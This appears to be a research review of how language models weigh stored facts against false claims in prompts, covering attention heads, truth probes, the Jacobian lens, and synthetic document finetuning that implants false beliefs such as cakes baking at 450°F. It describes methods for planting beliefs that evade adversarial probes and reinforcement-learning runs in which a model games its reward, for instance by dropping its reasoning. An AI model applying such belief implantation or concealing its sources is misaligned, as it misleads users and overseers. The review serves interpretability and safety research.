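In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin and colleagues (2024) distinguished memory heads, which are attention heads that promote the answer the model recalls, from context heads, which promote the answer in the prompt. They could shift a model towards one answer by removing heads that favoured the other. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu and colleagues (2024) also traced the conflict between a fact and a statement contradicting it to particular heads. Minder and colleagues (2024) found a direction in the model's activations that controls how much the model relies on its context.

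Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that heads do not have fixed roles, so we can't look for the stored answer only in the memory heads and ignore the rest. They asked a small Gemma model about capitals after giving it either one false sentence or a passage of invented supporting evidence. The table shows how knocking out each of four influential heads changed the probability of the prompt's answer and of the stored one.

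| Head removed | One false sentence: prompt's answer | One false sentence: stored answer | Persuasive passage: prompt's answer | Persuasive passage: stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

The last two heads make the prompt's answer less likely when only a single sentence supports it and more likely when a passage does, probably because a head's effect depends on what earlier layers have passed to it. Li and colleagues call all four "context heads", although removing a head that favours the context should make the prompt's answer less likely.

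Whole layers were no more consistent. Li and colleagues knocked out the attention in each of the model's 26 layers and found only six where this made the stored answer more likely in all three conditions: with no conflict, with a false sentence and with a passage.

Changes that help individually can also cancel out when combined. After a persuasive passage, the stored answer had a probability of 0.03. Intervening on the most helpful component raised it to 0.12, and on the top three to 0.24, but with the top ten it fell back to 0.14. To avoid this, Li and colleagues ran the model twice on the same prompt. They saved the outputs of a few reliable heads from the first run and added scaled copies of them during the second. This almost completely reversed the model's preference for the prompt's answer, even after a persuasive passage.

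The split between heads that use memory and heads that use context seems more consistent when the task itself changes. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) looked for the heads that identify which task a set of worked examples demonstrates. It found different heads for tasks that need recall from the weights and tasks that need reading from the context, in every model tested except one without conventional attention. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) studied a related case, in which a model gives in to a user's opinion, and found the clearest signals in a small number of middle-layer heads. Some heads do specialise, but a head's label from one kind of prompt does not reliably predict what it will do when memory and text conflict in another.

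### How a false claim can interfere with recall

Before a model can output the location of a famous building, it has to retrieve stored information about that building. Earlier research on factual recall attributes much of this retrieval to the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the small networks that follow attention in each layer. MLPs in the early and middle layers add associated facts at the tokens of the building's name. Attention heads at the end of the prompt then extract the fact needed to answer the question.

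In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) studied this process in models that accept both text and images. Each prompt made a false claim in words, then asked about a building, artwork or celebrity identified by name or by picture. They kept only cases where the model recognised the subject and knew the correct answer. Gemma-3-12B gave a building's true country only 2% of the time when the prompt named the building, compared with 83% when it showed a picture instead.

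Paraselli and colleagues attribute the gap to timing. The model recognises a name early enough for attention to connect it with the false claim, which weakens the MLPs' recall. The model takes more layers to recognise a picture, and by then the MLPs have already added the stored facts.

They tested this for named subjects by comparing runs on the same prompt:

1. In an ordinary run, they recorded the margin between the stored answer and the prompt's answer, along with the MLP outputs over the name.
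2. They then stopped the name's tokens from attending to the false claim, from the first layer up to a chosen one. The margin moved strongly towards the stored answer.
3. They kept the block in place but restored the MLP outputs from the ordinary run. Most of the shift disappeared.

Attention to the claim therefore seems to work mainly by changing what the MLPs add. But the margin is a difference, so it would also move this way if the MLPs were carrying the prompt's answer rather than failing to recall the stored one. Another experiment makes this less likely, because knocking out the MLPs over a name had relatively little effect on the margin. If the MLPs were carrying the prompt's answer, knocking them out should have weakened it. For pictures, knocking them out moved the answer substantially towards the prompt. The effects were strongest in the early layers for Gemma and Qwen and in layers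 9 to 14 for Ministral.

On this account, the prompt mostly prevents the model from fully recalling a fact, rather than overwriting one it has already recalled. But Ministral-3-8B gave the true country for 89% of named buildings despite the false claim, so any suppression in that model rarely changed the answer. Gemma-3-27B mostly followed the prompt even for pictures, which we wouldn't expect from the timing explanation unless the two Gemma models also differ in some other way.

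Recall of a stored fact can weaken without the model having judged the fact false. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which models disregarded their learned answers in over 60% of cases when any passage came first, even an irrelevant one. A passage about medieval poetry, for example, gives no reason to doubt who directed a film. Some of the suppression may occur simply because the model has a text to read from.

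### Where the prompt's answer pulls ahead

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (*Overthinking the Truth*, 2023) gave models worked examples with wrong answers and then a new question of the same kind. They could often read the correct answer from the middle layers, before later layers moved towards the kind of answer in the false examples. They also found late heads that copy false information from the examples, and removing these heads reduced the effect. This is the clearest support for the view that the model first works out the truth and the context then overrides it.

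Such results come from the logit lens. This method takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the model's final step, which converts activations into probabilities for the next token. The result is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, applied it to 31 models from four families, using prompts like the one about Lyon. At each layer ℓ they calculated

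Δ_ℓ = log P_ℓ(prompt's answer) − log P_ℓ(stored answer).

For simple facts, the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network in all the model families. Halawi and colleagues used different tasks and looked at the middle layers, so their findings don't conflict with this result. But it suggests that not every false statement produces a visible stage where the true answer is clearly ahead before the model switches to the false one. The logit lens can also miss a fact that the model represents in a form its final step can't decode, so "Paris" may be present well before it shows up as a likely answer.

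Fouilhé and colleagues also tested a denial, replacing "The capital of Poland is London" with "The capital of Poland is not London", which is true and gives no reason to answer "London". The negation made Pythia-12B prefer "London" or its equivalent 42 percentage points less often, but it made little difference in Pythia-160M. The smallest model apparently copies the city whether or not the sentence negates it. Putting about 128 tokens of other text between the denial and the question weakened the effect of "not". A model can therefore be influenced by a claim that the text explicitly rejects, and the effect of the rejection may fade faster than the effect of the claim. However, the experiment used only the Pythia models, which are old.

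### Pushing a claim towards "true" or "false"

The experiments above trace which answer a model gives. Schouten and colleagues tested whether the truth direction itself has a causal effect by changing how a model represented a premise and measuring the effect on a hypothesis that depended on that premise.

They used Llama 2 13B and the science questions from their earlier tests. They shifted the activations in layers 8 to 14 towards "false" at the word "correct" after each premise and at the full stop that followed. The shift equalled the distance between the average true and average false activations. They then used the same direction to measure how true the model represented the hypothesis to be.

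When Schouten and colleagues shifted the premise along this direction, hypotheses it supported became less probable and hypotheses it contradicted became more probable. If the shift had simply carried over to the hypothesis, we would expect both kinds to move the same way. The opposite changes suggest that the model uses the premise's position along this direction when it draws an inference.

The largest change was only about ten percentage points, for supported hypotheses. Replacing "correct" with "incorrect" in the text lowered the average for supported hypotheses by 23 points in the same model, as measured by its most accurate logistic regression probe. The probes behind the two figures may differ, but the truth direction seems to be only one of the ways the label takes effect. The intervention also doesn't show whether the direction represents what the text asserts or what the model itself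 knows. The two agree at the word "correct" after a true premise, so pushing towards "false" there might weaken either.

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), steering a model towards disbelief in an answer it had just given made it more likely to retract the answer. The model tended to first add details that could help check the answer, such as a person's birthplace. Steering also increased the model's attention to the answer and changed the information that attention drew from it. Steering in the same direction still affected retraction after the model was trained further to retract wrong answers more reliably.

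Such effects don't always carry over to a new context. Lampinen and colleagues' steering direction, which normally makes Gemma more likely to answer "Yes", had the opposite effect after the chakras conversation but still worked as intended after the consciousness conversation. They had included opposite-day examples when fitting this direction too, but that didn't prevent the reversal. Checking a direction in one long conversation is also not enough to establish that it will work in another. The experiment doesn't show that the effects of their factuality direction can also reverse, because that direction comes from a later position, after the answer.

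A failed attempt to steer a model is also hard to interpret. In Qwen2.5-3B, Steele and colleagues tried to make the model report an object's colour in a painting instead of its real colour. A direction built by subtracting average activations succeeded 58% of the time, no more often than a random direction. A single direction optimised for the switch reached 88%, and a set of four reached 100%. Had they tried only the first method, they might have concluded that no small set of directions controls the choice.

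### Four standards for a belief

A direction can pass a causal test without qualifying as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein provide a broader test with four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They include each standard because something that isn't a belief can meet the other three.

High accuracy on questions the model can be expected to know the answers to isn't enough to show that a probe tracks what the model represents as true. Herrmann and Levinstein found that probes that scored over 80% on common facts fell to 40–60% accuracy once the data included negated sentences.

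A coherent method for detecting what a model represents as true should work on paraphrases, negations and combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". The probabilities it gives a claim and its negation should add up to one. But what most Westerners believe can be about as coherent as the truth, so a coherent signal may be tracking that instead.

Uniformity requires one method of reading to work across subjects. If the truth direction pointed one way for cities and the opposite way for arithmetic, Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as two methods, even though both directions lie on the same line. They regard this standard as partly pragmatic, because a signal that needs a new method for every subject is of little use for finding out what a model thinks about an unfamiliar one.

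The test for use is whether the model relies on the verdict. In one of their examples, a user wants to stay dry in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Pushing the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" should make the model more likely to recommend the newspaper. This is a stricter test than asking the model whether the sentence is true, because the belief has to affect a decision about something else.

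Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four standards to the residual stream and to individual attention heads.

| Standard | What it would mean for a claim about Paris | Mendozza and Søgaard's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "Paris is the capital of France" gets the verdict "true" | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | The negated sentence gets the opposite verdict | Moderate across models |
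| Uniformity | The same direction also works for rivers and arithmetic | Truth directions are consistent across domains when the training data is diverse |
| Use | Moving the verdict changes what the model does | Steering reliably changes behaviour |

The results were particularly encouraging for individual heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that, on some standard philosophical accounts, models can have attitudes such as belief. One of these accounts is a minimal form of functionalism, which identifies a mental state by its role rather than by what it is made of.

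Coherence is the weakest of the four results and arguably the most important for falsity labels, since a label works much like a negation. The uniformity result also depends on training the probe on varied data, which is reasonable for building a tool but less impressive than finding a direction in one subject that works on all the others.

Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards also don't require a verdict to stay the same when the text contradicts it. They apply to a model at one moment, and leave open how its beliefs should relate to each other as a prompt or conversation continues. A head could meet all four on plain statements about Paris and then reverse its role after a persuasive passage about Lyon, as two of the heads in Li and colleagues' experiment did.

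### Whether the stored verdict survives

A false statement in the prompt doesn't remove the model's access to the fact, and rewording the question can be enough to recover it. Fouilhé and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B prompts that stated a false capital for a country. With the usual "Q: … A:" format, the model preferred the true capital to the one in the prompt in 0% of cases. When they replaced the question with "Of course, the capital of France is" (or another country), it preferred the true capital in 95%. The false sentence came first in both prompts, and later words can't change activations over earlier ones, so the model processed that sentence identically in both. The difference in results must therefore come from what the model computed afterwards.

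This could mean that the model keeps both answers and chooses between them, or that it recalls the fact again when the wording requires it. The best evidence for keeping both comes from prompts that state two values. In OLMo-2, Steele and colleagues removed the small set of directions that selects a character's belief. Correct answers about the belief fell from 96% to 0%, and the model tended to give the real colour instead. When they removed the directions that select reality, correct answers about reality fell from 100% to 2%. Removing random directions had almost no effect. Since the model could still report one answer after losing the other, both must have been available.

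The model's representations of the colour words also encode which account each word belongs to. Steele and colleagues found that a probe could tell a believed colour from a real one with perfect accuracy in layers 1 to 28 of Qwen2.5-7B. But the model selects an account only later, when it reaches the question. It might similarly encode that the Lyon sentence is false while reading it, but not use that information when answering.

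In the last layers, the real value and the alternative one reach the output through separate heads. Steele and colleagues' companion paper identified the eight heads that did most to promote each value and found no overlap between the two groups in any of three model families. In Qwen2.5-3B, both groups were in layers 31 to 33.

All of these values came from the text, though, and recalling a fact from the weights is more fragile. Evidence from Paraselli and colleagues suggests that a contradicting claim can weaken recall in the early and middle layers, before the model has retrieved a complete answer. What remains of the recalled answer then competes with the prompt's answer, and the outcome becomes visible in the second half of the network. I think "partly suppressed, then outcompeted" describes this better than "preserved" or "overwritten". How much remains varies with the model, the strength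 of the false context and the wording of the question.

That conclusion is about the stored answer, "Paris". The evidence that a model also stores a verdict on the Lyon sentence is much weaker. To encode the sentence as false while the text asserts it, a model would have to recall "Paris", compare it with "Lyon" and keep the result separate from the text's claim. Schouten and colleagues found that a truth direction influences later inferences, but found no layer where a useful probe was unaffected by what the text said. No one has yet isolated a verdict that stays the same whether the text presents the sentence as true or false, and shown that the model uses it.

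## Training false claims into a model, with and without signs that they are unreliable

A false sentence in the prompt conflicts with a fact still stored in the model's weights. Training can change the weights so that the model gives the false answer even when nothing in its context suggests it. The main way to do this deliberately is synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model on thousands of machine-written documents that present a false claim as true. Safety researchers use SDF to test auditing methods and to study how a model behaves in situations that would be hard to stage.

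### A world where cakes bake at 450°F

One of the false claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted is that the standard oven temperature for a cake is 450°F, when it is really about 350°F. Their version of SDF has four steps:

1. They write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world where the claim is true, with background and supporting reasons.
2. A language model invents types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, then ideas for each type, then the documents themselves. It revises each document once.
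3. They put a short tag at the front of every document and don't train the model to predict the tag. They also add an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these measures, the finished model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
4. They train the model to predict the text of 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages.

The synthetic documents average about 500 tokens, so training on one false claim uses roughly 20 million tokens. Most experiments used Llama 3.3 70B.

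Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with two methods that take less compute. For prompting, they had a language model write 20 system prompts meant to be as persuasive as possible, and kept the one that worked best. For direct weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which alters a stored association, such as changing the temperature linked to baking cakes from 350°F to 450°F. AlphaEdit only accepts short, single-sentence edits, so they split each description into many edits.

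The 24 claims fell into four groups by plausibility. The first group described events after the model's training data ended, so nothing the model had learned contradicted them. The second gave false but conceivable accounts of earlier events, such as a golfer turning down a rival league in 2022. The third contained subtle technical errors, and the fourth contained egregious ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

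### Using the claim and defending it

A model that has only learned to repeat "450°F" should fail when it has to use the temperature without being asked for it. Slocum and colleagues tested this by asking for smart-oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claims or the facts.

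Three tests then challenged the models on the false claims. In one, the system prompt told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that assumed the false claim. In the third, a second model argued against the claim over four turns of conversation.

| Test | Prompting | Direct weight editing | SDF |
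|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the claim in indirectly related tasks | Usually | Rarely | Usually |
| Keeps the claim under scrutiny and debate | Often gives it up | Does poorly | Usually keeps it, less so for egregious claims |
| Standard truth probe reads the claim as true | Usually | Does poorly | Usually, except for the most egregious claims |
| Adversarial probe fails to pick out the claim | Rarely | Rarely | Only for the most plausible claims |

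Direct editing tended to implant one consequence of a claim without the others, and making more edits per claim didn't consistently help. SDF seems to spread a claim so widely because its training text is varied. When the model was trained instead on paraphrases of one description, it still gave the false answer to direct questions but used the claim much less in related reasoning.

More reasoning made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, write up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning and check its own knowledge for contradictions. In one transcript, it writes that 350°F is common advice but still settles on 450°F. Models reversed their initial position during reasoning in at most 10% of cases. They may never have learned to use reasoning to question what they take to be facts, so a model trained to do this might do better.

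Models trained on egregiously false claims behaved less consistently. A model trained on the inverse cube law applied it to physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The correct law was evidently still available in the weights, and the wording of the task determined which law the model used.

### Why a prompted falsehood can pass a truth probe

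Two results in the table appear to contradict each other, since prompted models often abandon a false claim when someone challenges it, but a standard truth probe classifies the claim as true.

Slocum and colleagues used logistic regression to fit this probe to activations at layer 35 from 200 true and false answers to questions about unrelated subjects, such as whether an entity is a company or a plant. They then applied it to multiple-choice questions about the implanted claims. An implanted claim counted as a success only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the correct answer as false, which for the cake question meant "450°F" as true and "350°F" as false. Prompting often met this criterion, so the prompt had affected the representation of the correct answer as well as the false one.

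The probe's reading of a prompted claim also depends on the rest of the prompt. When Slocum and colleagues added the instruction telling the model to scrutinise its beliefs, the reading fell further for prompted claims than for claims implanted by SDF. This fits the earlier evidence from single prompts and conversations, where truth probes largely followed what the context presented as true. A persuasive system prompt creates a context in which cakes bake at 450°F, and the instruction to be sceptical changes that context. After SDF, the prompt contains no such passage for the model to discount, and the claim survives the instruction.

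Slocum and colleagues conclude that the prompted model's underlying belief never changed. That is plausible, but the test with the sceptical instruction isn't strong evidence for it, because the prompted model received two conflicting instructions and may just be following the more explicit one. The debates are better evidence because the opposing model has to give reasons, though a prompted model sometimes conceded that its story was inconsistent without returning to the truth.

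They also instructed a model to pretend that the false description was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly under scrutiny, much like the other prompted models. SDF therefore seems to do more than teach a model to pretend, if trained pretence would fail under scrutiny as easily as prompted pretence does.

When the team moved from multiple-choice questions to ordinary chat answers, the standard probe often gave the false claims high scores even in the original model, which had no implanted beliefs. A high score in that format is therefore little evidence of what training or prompting changed.

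### Adversarial probes and what they detect

A standard probe tests whether an implanted claim looks more like known truths or known falsehoods. It could classify the cake claim as true even if the model represented it differently from known truths in some other way. An adversarial probe is meant to detect any such difference. Its training data includes implanted falsehoods labelled "false", so it can use whatever direction best separates them from truths.

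For this test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They fitted a linear probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each subject. To detect the cake claim as false, the probe therefore had to rely on something the claim shared with other implanted falsehoods.

The probe detected most of the implanted claims. The exceptions were SDF claims in the two most plausible groups, including all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The linear difference the probe learned from the other subjects did not distinguish these claims from genuine knowledge.

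The claims about later events are the least informative about whether training can overwrite a fact, because the model had not already learned a contrary fact. The three claims about earlier events are more informative because the original training data contradicted them. However, failing to find a linear difference at one layer of a fairly small model does not show that there is none.

Even when the probe detects a false claim, the model may not disbelieve it. Synthetic documents differ in style from ordinary text and appear late in training, so claims learned from them might carry some trace of their origin. The 20 implanted true claims control for this because they come from the same kind of documents, and a probe that treats every trace of synthetic text as a sign of falsehood will misclassify them. When the probe was fitted without these true claims, it detected more of the false claims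 about earlier events, which suggests that it was partly detecting how the model had learned them.

The control may not remove every such clue. Slocum and colleagues analyzed the adversarial probe with a sparse autoencoder, which expresses activations as combinations of many simpler features. Some of the features the probe relied on respond to conspiracy theories or false geography, as expected of a truth probe. Others respond to hypothetical scenarios, or to things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents use words for surprise much more often than web pages do, and the team suspects that the probe relies on this difference. A model could represent "cakes bake at 450°F" as surprising and still treat it as true.

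### Does it matter who makes the claim?

People would probably trust information about ovens more from a culinary institute than from an anonymous comment. To test whether a source's authority similarly affects what a model learns during SDF, Slocum and colleagues had a language model revise the sources in their documents while changing as little else as possible. One version attributed the claims to real, well-known people and institutions, and another to believable fictional ones. A third removed all affiliations and marks of authority.

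None of this made much difference to how firmly the models adopted the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language did lower belief on some tests, most clearly when the model had to choose between two highly technical accounts of the world, so a mismatch in style could be part of the reason. Clear, direct statements of the claim and consistency between the documents mattered far more than realism.

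These results seem to conflict with an earlier study of the same question, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023), which showed that a model can learn to take in more from one source than from another. The sources were two meaningless six-character strings, or "tags", so the model couldn't have learned beforehand how reliable either one was.

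The training had two stages. Each definition consisted of a tag, an invented alias and the name of a famous person. The two tags were random characters, shown in the table as RELIABLE and UNRELIABLE.

| Stage | Definition in the training text | Questions and answers in the training text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | RELIABLE xyz Cleopatra | xyz was a queen, which fits Cleopatra |
| 1 | UNRELIABLE abc Socrates | abc lived in the UK, which doesn't fit Socrates |
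| 2 | RELIABLE bgn Darwin | None |
| 2 | UNRELIABLE qwe Curie | None |

The definitions and questions were separate training examples, so the model had to connect them through its weights. When asked about the new aliases after stage 2, the model answered as though bgn was Darwin more often than it answered as though qwe was Curie. Nothing in stage 2 rewarded this difference, so stage 1 must have changed how the model learned from later text. The effect was small but held across 20 runs with different aliases and tags. In the Pythia family, it first became noticeable at a billion parameters and was stronger in larger models.

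Unreliable definitions still had some influence. In stage 1, the model answered questions about an alias slightly worse when trained on a definition that contradicted the answers than when trained without a definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think that training on text where "abc" appears next to "Socrates" is enough to make the model associate them, even when the association makes its predictions worse.

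In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the tag perfectly predicted whether a definition would be useful, and when they made it uninformative, the tags no longer had different effects. Slocum and colleagues' revised documents, by contrast, gave the model no comparable evidence that a culinary institute is more reliable than an unnamed writer. The model could only have learned this from its original training, whose influence had to outweigh 40,000 documents that all agreed. A model can thus learn to discount a source, but ordinary signs of authority don't seem to have much effect by default.

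### How a model might discount a source

One explanation for the tag effect concerns gradients. A gradient is the list of changes to the weights that would increase the loss on an example fastest, and training moves a small step the other way. If L_d is the loss on a definition and L_q the loss on a related question, a step of size η on the definition changes the question's loss by approximately

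ΔL_q ≈ −η ∇L_d · ∇L_q.

Learning the definition also improves the answer when the two gradients point in similar directions. If they are at right angles, the model can memorise "qwe Curie" as a string of words without getting better at questions about qwe. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that after stage 1, the gradients were more closely aligned for new definitions with the reliable tag than for those with the unreliable one, but they don't know what causes the alignment.

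Another explanation is that the model stores both kinds of definition but learns to retrieve only the reliable kind. The researchers looked for a stored label by fitting a linear probe to the activations for a question about an alias. The probe predicted which tag the alias had come with only when the alias came before the tag in each definition, although the model favoured the reliable tag in either order.

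The model in the tag-first experiment relied less on unreliable definitions, even though a linear probe found no label marking them as unreliable. A warning may therefore affect how much a model learns from a text without leaving a record of the warning that the model could use later.

### Documents that announce their own falsehood

Slocum and colleagues also tested outright warnings, which are a stronger sign of unreliability than a doubtful source. These warnings are the closest match to the report's opening example, the invented Lyon articles with banners. The researchers put a notice at the top of every synthetic document that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version of the notice summarised the false description and identified the untrue parts.

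Both versions weakened the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. An even more conspicuous notice, which called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", didn't help either. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models cited the notice and labelled the contents false, but after training on the same documents, they answered as if the contents were true.

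This is the training version of "flagged false, encoded true", judged by the model's later behaviour. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model may not use its ability to recognise a false document while training on it, or that it may recognise the falsehood and absorb the claim anyway.

Warnings may have so little effect because of the training objective. Storing "450°F" helps a model predict the next word of a document about ovens, whether or not the document begins with a warning. If every document about the claim carries the warning, nothing in the training data shows the model that the claim stops applying when the warning is absent. The tags in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment did provide this kind of information, since what followed from a definition depended on its tag.

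An instruction to pretend worked much better. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on chats with a system prompt that described the facts as false and instructed it to act as if they were true. Once they removed the system prompt, the model no longer treated the claims as true. They suggest that the training mainly changed a role-playing part of the model and left its ordinary truthful behaviour unchanged. That would fit with Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that training a model to play a historical character barely changed its truth signal.

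A less psychological explanation is that a model doesn't need to store the false facts in its weights to predict the answers when it can read them in the system prompt. This can't fully explain the result, because the longer warning also summarised the false facts and prevented very little belief. The format also mattered, because the same instruction to pretend reduced belief without eliminating it when it came before ordinary documents instead of chats.

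Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a small test in which the claim itself contained the denial. They skipped stage 1 and used "is" and "is not" as the two tags. The model learned "is" statements better than "is not" statements when tested with direct questions about the person's name, but not when tested with questions about attributes such as the country where the person lived. "qwe is not Curie" may therefore leave some of the same associations as "qwe is Curie", or neither kind of statement may have had much effect on the answers about attributes.

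### One model for any false claim

SDF requires a new training run for every set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger tried to replace these runs with a single one that would make a model believe any claim a user put in a "facts" tag in its system prompt. If this worked, a claim in the context would behave like one in the weights, which would remove the difference between prompting and SDF described above.

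The researchers generated roughly 10,000 false claims and many documents about each. Every training example put a claim in the tag, followed by a document that took the claim for granted, and the model learned to predict only the document. After training on these documents alone, the model still acted on the false claims when the tag was absent. To prevent this, the researchers added ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or a tag containing an irrelevant claim, and trained the model to answer them as the original model would. Training seems to confine a claim to marked text more reliably when it also includes examples of how to respond without the marker.

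On simple questions about claims the main model, Qwen3-8B, had never seen in training, the belief rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. The increase was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of training claims. A stricter count, which excludes every answer that mentions the prompt as its source, gives about 0.54 after 100 claims and 0.76 after 4,000.

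In one transcript, the tag contains the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When asked how old the company is, the model treats the claim as something it has always known and calculates an age of 28. On indirect questions like this one, the trained model came close to matching models trained on the specific claim with SDF, except for claims about recent events.

The trained model did less well when users disputed a claim. After a user twice insisted that the claim was wrong, it maintained the claim in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models with SDF on the specific claim were more resistant. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the claims but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases, so most of its apparent belief is open compliance with the tag.

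### Reading unspoken doubt with the Jacobian lens

Sutradhar and Roger also looked at the model's activations, because its behaviour can't show whether it takes the claim in the tag as true or has learned to go along with it. They used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens turns an activation from a middle layer into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

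Unlike the logit lens, which assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer, the Jacobian lens first translates the activation into the form used in the last layer. If h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ and h_final is the activation after the last layer, the translation is

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ], and then lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

The derivative measures how much a small change at layer ℓ affects the final activation at the same position or a later one. E is an average over positions and many different texts. W_U is the model's matrix for scoring every token, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging removes effects specific to a single prompt and leaves the words that an activation generally makes more likely.

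For example, a model reading that Lyon is the capital of France might have "wrong" near the top of its list, even if it is about to write something else. In tests by Gurnee and colleagues, the lens registered a bug in code that a model was reading, and the word "fictional" when a model was playing another character. The lens is approximate and only covers concepts that fit in a single token. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the representations it reveals work somewhat like a global workspace, which in one theory of the brain makes a few of the brain's contents widely available. According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the lens finds something significant whether or not this comparison holds.

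Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the ten highest-ranked tokens at each position and layer were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table shows the average count at the end of the tag, which comes after the claim and before any question.

| Model | False claim in the tag | True claim in the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| SDF on the same claim | 0.006 | – |
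| SDF on a different claim | 0.324 | – |
| Trained to believe the tag | 0.013 | 0.010 |

The original model's result is arguably the most interesting one on whether memory and context stay separate. The prompt presents the claim as fact, with no hint that it is false, but the activations still lean towards words of doubt. That doubt must come from what the model learned in training. This is better evidence than the experiments on individual attention heads that the model stores a judgment that a sentence is false, although nobody has removed the signal to see whether the model uses it.

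Slocum and colleagues' standard probe gave the opposite result and classified prompted falsehoods as true. They used a different model and chose their prompts to be persuasive, whereas a bare claim in a tag gives the model no reason to accept it. They also read activations at the answer, not at the end of the claim. A model could well represent a claim as false while reading it and then represent "450°F" as the right answer for the conversation.

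The count wouldn't work unchanged on a claim with an explicit falsity label, since the lens might just be picking up the label.

### What happens when a measure becomes a target

After the document training, the model still sometimes wrote that "the provided facts" supported its answer. Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to discourage this. The model received a reward of 1 if it acted as though the claim was true and never named the tag or system prompt as the source, even in its written reasoning, and 0 otherwise.

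Before this stage, a model that was only following the prompt would often mention the prompt as its source, so an answer without such a mention suggested something closer to belief. Once training penalises these mentions, a model can improve its score either by adopting the claim or by omitting the source, so the same score is weaker evidence of belief than before.

In some of the failed training runs, the score did not reliably measure what it was meant to measure. In one, the model stopped reasoning almost entirely and reached a belief rate of 1.0. In another, the researchers required a minimum length of reasoning, but 17% of the rewarded responses were still not genuine cases of belief.

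The Jacobian lens partly addresses this problem because the reward never depended on it. The falsity count stayed near zero after reinforcement learning, and refitting the lens on each trained model didn't change the result. Among the claims tested on the final model, those with higher falsity counts were less likely to survive two rounds of objections, with a correlation of −0.37. Before reinforcement learning, the correlation was 0.03, so the count was almost no use for predicting which claims that version would defend.

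The lens is also not fully independent of the training, because it measures what an activation disposes the model to say, and the synthetic documents had trained the model to write confidently about false claims. The pipeline removed hedging and any allusion to the true version from these documents. Such training could suppress words like "wrong" while leaving some other traces of the fact unchanged. The count also fell for false statements in the system prompt outside the tag, from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. The models may have become less sceptical of system prompts, or may just be less likely to use words of doubt.

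Gurnee and colleagues give some reason to think the distinction is not so sharp. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Words related to those principles then appeared in the lens during ordinary tasks, and the model behaved better on those tasks. Removing the new representations undid most of the improvement. If a model reasons partly with representations of what it might say, training it not to express doubt could also reduce the role of doubt in its reasoning.

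Sutradhar and Roger's English word list contains "false" and "mistaken" but not "fictional" or "pretend", so a model that represented the claim as part of a game might score close to zero. Counting words for fiction and pretence as well would be a simple way to check this.

### Effects on the model's other beliefs

Implanting a false claim can affect what a model represents as true about other things. One experiment probed Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters after SDF on claims about baking, a new dwarf planet, and arithmetic that changes with location. In the original 8-billion-parameter model, a truth probe gave ordinary true statements an average probability of 0.90 and false ones 0.02. After SDF, this gap of 0.88 shrank to between 0.67 and 0.78, depending on the claim. Refitting the probe after SDF didn't remove the effect.

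Training on neutral dialogues left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematical reasoning, which contained no deliberate falsehoods, reduced it to 0.75. Some of the damage may therefore come from training on any narrow and unusual kind of text, rather than from the falsehoods. The test included only 40 true and false statements.

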